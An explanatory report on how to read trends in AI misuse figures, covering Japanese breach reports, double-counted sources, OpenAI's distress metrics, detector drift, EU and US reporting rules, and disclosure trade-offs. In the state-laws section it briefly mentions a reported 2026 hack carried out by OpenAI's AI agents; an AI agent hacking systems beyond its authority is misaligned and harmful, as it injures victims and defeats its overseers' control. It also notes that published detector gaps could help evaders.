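The commission counts reports in the month it receives them. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), but the break-in may be much older. On October 7 the commission published a warning about large leaks (*「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表*, 2026), which may have led companies to check their systems and find old breaches. The figures are also preliminary. In 24% of October's reports, companies did not yet know how many people were affected, compared with 3% of April's.

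One attack can produce several reports, because a company and the contractor that handles its data may both have to file. An attack on November 13 on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, caused breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company reported its breach, that attack alone would add more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

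An increase in reports per attack could explain the whole October rise only if the average attack produced five times as many reports as in September. If it produced three times as many, there would still have been about 70% more attacks per day. The rise in very large leaks also suggests a real increase, because a company that has lost a million customers' records is less likely to miss the loss or keep it quiet. But one attack on a shared supplier can also cause several large leaks.

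A change in how companies classify leaks is a less likely cause. Japan received 19,417 reports of personal data breaches in the year to March 2026, down from 21,007 the year before, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026). Only 1,256 of the reports in the year to March 2026 concerned unauthorised access. If companies had reclassified a tenth of the others as unauthorised access, they would have added about 150 such reports a month, which would nearly double the spring figures but still leave them far below October's.

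Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives a smaller increase, with 193 incidents at Japanese companies in October, up 138% on September, while the commission's daily rate rose about five-fold. The gap would make sense if the smaller count treated an attack on a supplier as one incident. Both counts rely on companies to disclose their breaches, so they share some errors, but since both rose, it is hard to argue that nothing changed.

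The link between AI and the Japanese rise is mostly conjecture. The commission's summary doesn't mention AI, and *Double Trouble* describes many of the breaches only as "thought to be" AI-assisted. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office called AI use a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The office also traced several breaches to poor basic security, as 梅林 (2026) reported in *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認*. Nobody has shown that the same tools were used in Britain and Japan, so the AI link from Britain can't be assumed to explain the Japanese numbers.

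### One study counted three times

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts now appears in at least two places that look like outside evidence. One is the OECD's monitor, which lists the study as an incident under the title *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers*. The entry's AI-written summary refers to "a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks", but the study can't show that there was one.

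The other is Verizon's 2026 breach report, which used an earlier version of the same data. Mengesha and colleagues cite that report as one reason to assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks on financial firms now involve AI.

A reader who treats the study, the OECD entry and Verizon's report as three separate sources would reach 95% confidence in the earlier example, when the evidence supports only 73%. Verizon's report also covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, using data from police, insurers and forensic firms, and that part does not depend on Anthropic. However, Mengesha and colleagues found no source that sorts financial firms' breaches by how much AI the attackers used.

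News coverage can also make one source look like several. Martin's and Johnson's November 24 articles both report the British agency's statement, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the same commission figures as Nippon.com. NCMEC's child-safety totals consist largely of reports that the companies themselves filed, although they look like official statistics. To count the independent sources, a reader has to trace each figure back to whoever first observed the misuse.

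By that test, Anthropic's logs, the incidents reported to the British agency and the breaches reported to the Japanese commission are three separate sources. But they measure different things, so a rise in all three would not confirm that Anthropic's own users had become more dangerous. Forensic firms could provide a closer check by examining a random sample of breaches every quarter and recording, under fixed rules, whether the attackers used AI and which model.

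## How to write and read a misuse trend report

Outside sources can rarely show what happened on one company's service, so readers depend on how the company presents its own figures. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These are safety metrics rather than misuse metrics, since a person in distress hasn't broken any rule, but the statistical problem is the same. OpenAI is counting something rare in an enormous amount of traffic, and when it publishes the next figure, people will want to know whether things have got worse.

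### Comparing OpenAI's next figure with its first

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on such low numbers, and that future figures may not be directly comparable with these. For example, if a revised detector wrongly counted 0.05% of users instead of 0.02%, the published 0.07% for psychosis and mania would become 0.10%, even though no more users were unwell. OpenAI says it tolerates some false positives to find more of the real cases, but it doesn't publish the rate of false positives or of missed cases.

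Rounding adds to the uncertainty. If OpenAI publishes 0.08% next time, the change could be anything from almost nothing to a rise of 30%.

OpenAI gives each estimate in two units.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The share of users also rises when everyone sends more messages a week, even if the share of messages stays the same. Adding up the first column doesn't give the total share of users, because one person can appear in several rows. The share in at least one row lies between 0.15% and 0.37%.

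The service has changed since October 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so an unchanged rate of 0.15% would now mean at least 1.35 million people a week. It also announces a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. If some people write less openly after naming one, the measured rate could fall even if no one feels better.

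Counting the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents wouldn't solve this, because a low count can mean either that few teenagers are in danger or that the alerts don't work. Chakarian (2026) reported such a failure in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

OpenAI also measured how much a model update had improved ChatGPT's answers in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. In real traffic, undesirable answers became 65% less common. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the share of good answers rose from 27% to 92%, so undesirable answers fell by 89%. Clinicians found a reduction of only 39%, but they were comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. A later report could show an apparent improvement or decline just by switching between these tests.

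To compare the next distress figure with the first, a reader would need to know whether OpenAI used the same definitions and detector for both, which weeks it measured, and how the ages and countries of its users had changed. If OpenAI still has a sample of conversations from October 2025, the best evidence would be to score it again with the new detector.

### An order of work

Suppose a company's flags rise from 1,300 per million conversations in one half-year to 1,950 in the next, an increase of 50%. Traffic also grows, from 10 million conversations to 12 million, so the total number of flags rises by 80%, from 13,000 to 23,400. The company needs the total to plan its review staff, but an analyst looking for a cause should start with the rate.

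The analyst first checks that the company counted duplicates, warnings and late cases the same way in both half-years. The analyst then runs the first half-year's classifier on the second half-year's traffic. It flags 1,700 conversations per million, 250 fewer than the new version does. Holding the mix of users fixed lowers the rate by another 250, to 1,450. The remaining rise is 150 per million, or 12%. Adjusting for the user mix before the classifier could divide the other 500 differently between the two, but the remaining rise would be the same.

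| Step | Flags per million | What the company can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Check the counting rules | 1,300 to 1,950 (+50%) | It flagged a larger share of conversations |
| Use the same detector | 1,300 to 1,700 (+31%) | The kind of conversation that the old detector flags became more common |
| Hold the mix of users fixed | 1,300 to 1,450 (+12%) | The change in the recorded mix doesn't explain the whole rise |
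| Test for chance and false positives | +150, with a range of 90 to 210 | Misuse that the detector can recognise became more common |
| Check the timing | | No known launch, news event or season explains the rise |
| Look for outside confirmation | | The same kind of harm is rising elsewhere |

The range in the fourth row is a 95% confidence interval that assumes flags come in groups of four from the same account. A company with only a million conversations per half-year would get a range of about −55 to 355, so it could not rule out that nothing had changed.

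Even a rise too large to be chance may consist of false positives. Suppose 800 of the frozen classifier's 1,300 flags per million in the first half-year were correct, or 62%. If the 150 additional flags per million are all real misuse, about 66% of the 1,450 flags are now correct. If they are all mistakes, the share is about 55%. Experts could usually tell which is closer by reading a random sample of 500 of the later flags, drawn to match the old mix of users, because the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. If the additional flags are all real, detected misuse has risen by 19%, from 800 to 950 per million, and the 12% rise in flags understates the increase.

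The analyst then plots the adjusted rate by week. If the whole increase happened in one week, a news story or a single network of accounts is a more likely cause than a general change in behaviour. A slow climb that began two months before a product launch can't be due to the launch. The second half of the year includes the return to school, so the analyst should compare it with the same months of the previous year if the company has comparable data.

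The final step depends on the kind of misuse. If most of the additional cases are phishing, the analyst can ask banks and email providers whether they have seen more of it. If they haven't, the rise may still be real, because the company may have stopped the misuse before it reached any victims.

The company could then report that flags per million conversations rose by half. Of the 650 additional flags, it would attribute 250 to a new detector and 250 to a change in the mix of users, with 150 unexplained, give or take 60. If reviewers confirm the new detector's flags, the company should also say that its earlier figure was too low.

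### What a disclosure should contain

An outsider could check most of this if the company published the following:

- Exposure: the number of conversations and active accounts in each period. For image misuse, it should include the number of images that people uploaded or made.
- Segment shares: how much of the traffic came from each product, region and account-age group, with the flag rate for each. An "unknown" group should appear in the table too, because its growth can reveal a fault in the logs.
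- Dates of changes to detectors, policies, products and review staffing. Without dates, a reader can't tell whether a jump came before or after a change.
- Overlap periods: flag rates from both the old and the new detector on the same conversations, preferably from before and after the switch.
- Intervals that allow for many flags coming from one account, along with the number of different accounts.
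- Selection rules: how a conversation gets into the count, how many cases reviewers examined, how many they confirmed and how many were waiting at the end of the period.

The size of the backlog matters because review can fall far behind. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

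The company should choose its main metric and segments before it sees the results, and publish the same table whether the rate rises or falls. If it changes a definition, it should recalculate at least one earlier period using the new definition.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a misuse trend report. Since July 2025, online services have had to use standard templates for their transparency reports, because inconsistent reports were hard to compare, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025).

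*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the templates. Companies must explain any substantive change that affects how they calculate their numbers or would have altered earlier ones. They must also report how much illegal or banned content people see, such as its share of all views, which amounts to an estimate of prevalence. They must mark any corrected report as a new version and keep every version public for at least five years.

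The regulation also requires the precision and recall of automated systems. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rules, and recall is another name for sensitivity. If the figures are accurate and apply to all the flags, a reader can estimate the true number of cases:

true cases = flags × precision / recall

If a detector raises 1,300 flags with a precision of 62% and a recall of 80%, there were about 1,000 actual cases. The regulation doesn't require confidence intervals or results from the old and new detectors on the same traffic. Only the largest services must give user numbers for each country.

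The first reports under these rules were not reliable enough for such calculations. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the reports of eight large social networks for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy but only 0.15% recall for its moderation of users' content. Taken literally, that recall means its systems missed more than 600 violating items for each one they caught. YouTube may have calculated recall differently from other companies, since Facebook reported 52% and X almost 99%. The high accuracy is little evidence that YouTube's systems work well, because a system that flags nothing is also highly accurate when violations are rare.

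YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Dividing misuse cases by that number would make misuse per person look much rarer than it was.

European law also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, so Trujillo and colleagues could compare two official counts of the same activity.

| Actions in the second half of 2025 | Public database | Company's report |
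|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, on its own initiative under its rules | 150,000 | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat, on its own initiative under its rules | 690,000 | 19.79 million |
| Snapchat, after notices of illegal content | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |

Anyone who compares one year's figure from the database with the next year's from the report could find a huge rise or fall that never happened. Submission dates can also mislead. Pinterest sent nothing to the database for 16 days in October and then caught up, so a chart by submission date would make its moderation appear to stop and then surge.

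OpenAI's European report for 2025 is also easy to misread. It lists ChatGPT, ChatGPT's search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, a developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora as the services it covers, but not apps that other companies build with OpenAI's models. OpenAI files each complaint under the category that the complainant chose, even when reviewers find a different violation, so fraud complaints may rise even if reviewers don't find more fraud.

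OpenAI's response times are also easy to misread. For each broad category, OpenAI publishes the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by the number of complaints. If one subcategory has 1,000 complaints that typically take an hour, and two others have ten complaints each that typically take 50 and 100 hours, the published figure is 50 hours. Adding one rare subcategory could change that figure considerably even if almost every complaint took as long as before.

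On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings additional duties by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Like other services of this size, OpenAI will have to report every six months instead of every year and give user numbers by country. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins its supervision, including how far a search engine's duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search for anything.

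### What American state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) that require reports of individual serious incidents, not misuse rates. These reports would not help anyone calculate a trend in ordinary fraud or phishing. Under California's SB 53, a company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, the state's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

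The legal definition of an incident is narrow. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the theft of a model's weights, catastrophic harm, and loss of control that causes death or injury among the incidents that Illinois covers. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's AI agents.

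The public will see little of what companies report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025). If the summary shows three incidents one year and nine the next, nobody outside the government will be able to tell whether the increase came from one company reporting more thoroughly.

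New laws could also raise the counts. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours for most reports, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company with three days to decide will report some events it would have ruled out after two weeks. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, so a rise in reports that year could come partly from the 72-hour deadline.

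California may expand incident reporting and require independent checks. In September 2026, its governor ordered state agencies to recommend ways to do so, with a deadline of November 16 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

### The dispute over openness

Unless a company publishes more, outsiders have to take its explanation on trust. OpenAI attributed the growth in its child-safety reports partly to greater review capacity, and Anthropic interpreted the higher risk ratings of banned accounts partly as a real change in behaviour. Both explanations may be right, but neither company published enough for outsiders to test them. Both companies also have a stake in which explanation is accepted, since they sell the service and are responsible for its safeguards.

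Companies that withhold data cite evasion, privacy and commercial secrecy. Evasion is a serious concern when the figures are detailed. A fraudster can do little with an overall sensitivity of 80%, but could use a table showing 95% for English and 40% for another language to choose which language to write in. European law already requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy of their automated systems by language. A company can reduce the risk by publishing broad categories and describing weaknesses only after fixing them.

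The privacy risk comes from small groups, since totals for millions of conversations reveal almost nothing about any one person. If a table shows two flagged accounts in a small country, both belonging to business customers, readers might be able to identify those customers. The company can merge such groups with others or leave them out.

Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside. Competitors would like to know how fast each product is growing, and CalMatters notes that companies often invoke trade secrets to avoid sharing information about their models. But OpenAI's Signals series already includes data on how its user base is changing, including its spread across regions and languages. A company that wants to keep its user numbers secret could set the first period's traffic to 100 and publish later periods relative to it. Readers could then calculate changes in the misuse rate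 without knowing the number of users.

Some figures, such as the sensitivity of a detector for biological weapons, should probably go only to an independent auditor. The auditor could rerun the analysis on the original logs and publish whether the company's conclusion holds. This protects the details better than full publication, but readers must trust the auditor, who may depend on the company for access and payment.

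Voluntary disclosure also puts the more open company at a disadvantage. Platformer welcomed OpenAI's distress figures for giving some sense of the problem's scale, but the figures also gave critics a number to quote, even though a competitor that published nothing might have had a higher rate. Companies' disclosure practices differ widely. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Legally requiring companies to publish the same basic table would remove much of this disadvantage.

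### Explaining away a real rise

An analyst who knows all the sources of drift can use them to dismiss a rise that is real. The frozen classifier in the example removed 250 flags, but it can't recognise techniques that people invented after engineers built it. The analyst should therefore also run the new detector on stored conversations from the first half-year. Suppose the results are:

| Flags per million | First half-year | Second half-year | Rise |
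|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 1,300 | 1,700 | 400 |
| New detector | 1,350 | 1,950 | 600 |

The new detector adds only 50 flags in the first half-year but 250 in the second, so much of the apparent detection effect may be a new kind of misuse that the old detector misses. If the new detector had instead flagged 1,550 in the first half-year, the rise would be 400 with either detector, and the analyst could be more confident in subtracting the 250.

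Adjusting for the mix of users can also hide a rise, because banned users may have opened some of the new accounts in a growing segment. Before calling those 250 flags drift, the analyst should read a sample of them and look for shared payment details or repeated prompts.

Companies may also look harder for an innocent explanation when the figures are bad. Suppose misuse stays constant for two years, but changes in the detector raise the measured rate by 10% in two half-years and lower it by 10% in the other two. A company that investigates only the rises will correct both of them and leave both falls in place, so its chart will show a false decline of 19%.

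### Acting before the cause is known

A company that mistakes drift for a wave of misuse may lock out honest users and take investigators away from more serious cases. The opposite mistake delays its response, which harms victims. Governments have the same problem, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench policies that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm.

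A simple rule is to take a precaution if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the rise is real, L is the harm that the precaution would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose stricter identity checks on new accounts would cost the company and its honest users $100,000 a month, and would prevent $1 million in fraud if the rise is real. The checks are worthwhile if p is above 10%. In the earlier example, a rise in one company's metric put the probability at 73%, well above that threshold. Insisting on 95% would make sense only if the checks cost $950,000.

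Waiting can still be better if a few more days would settle the question and little harm would occur meanwhile. For misuse that could kill many people, L is so large that even a small probability justifies a burdensome precaution, provided it would work. A single credible case may be enough to justify acting, even without a trend.

Reversible measures suit the early stage best. The company can assign more reviewers, limit how fast new accounts can send requests, or add checks to the affected product. Each measure should end on a set date unless new evidence supports keeping it. Permanent bans and public claims about a crime wave need stronger evidence because they are harder to take back.

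Any precaution also changes the data. If the company tightens its rules in the week flags peak, the number of flags will probably fall afterwards whether or not the new rules helped, because an unusually high week tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The company should save a random sample of conversations from before the change, with strict limits on who can read it. For milder misuse such as spam, it can first apply the new checks to a random half of new accounts and see whether flags fall further there than in the other half.
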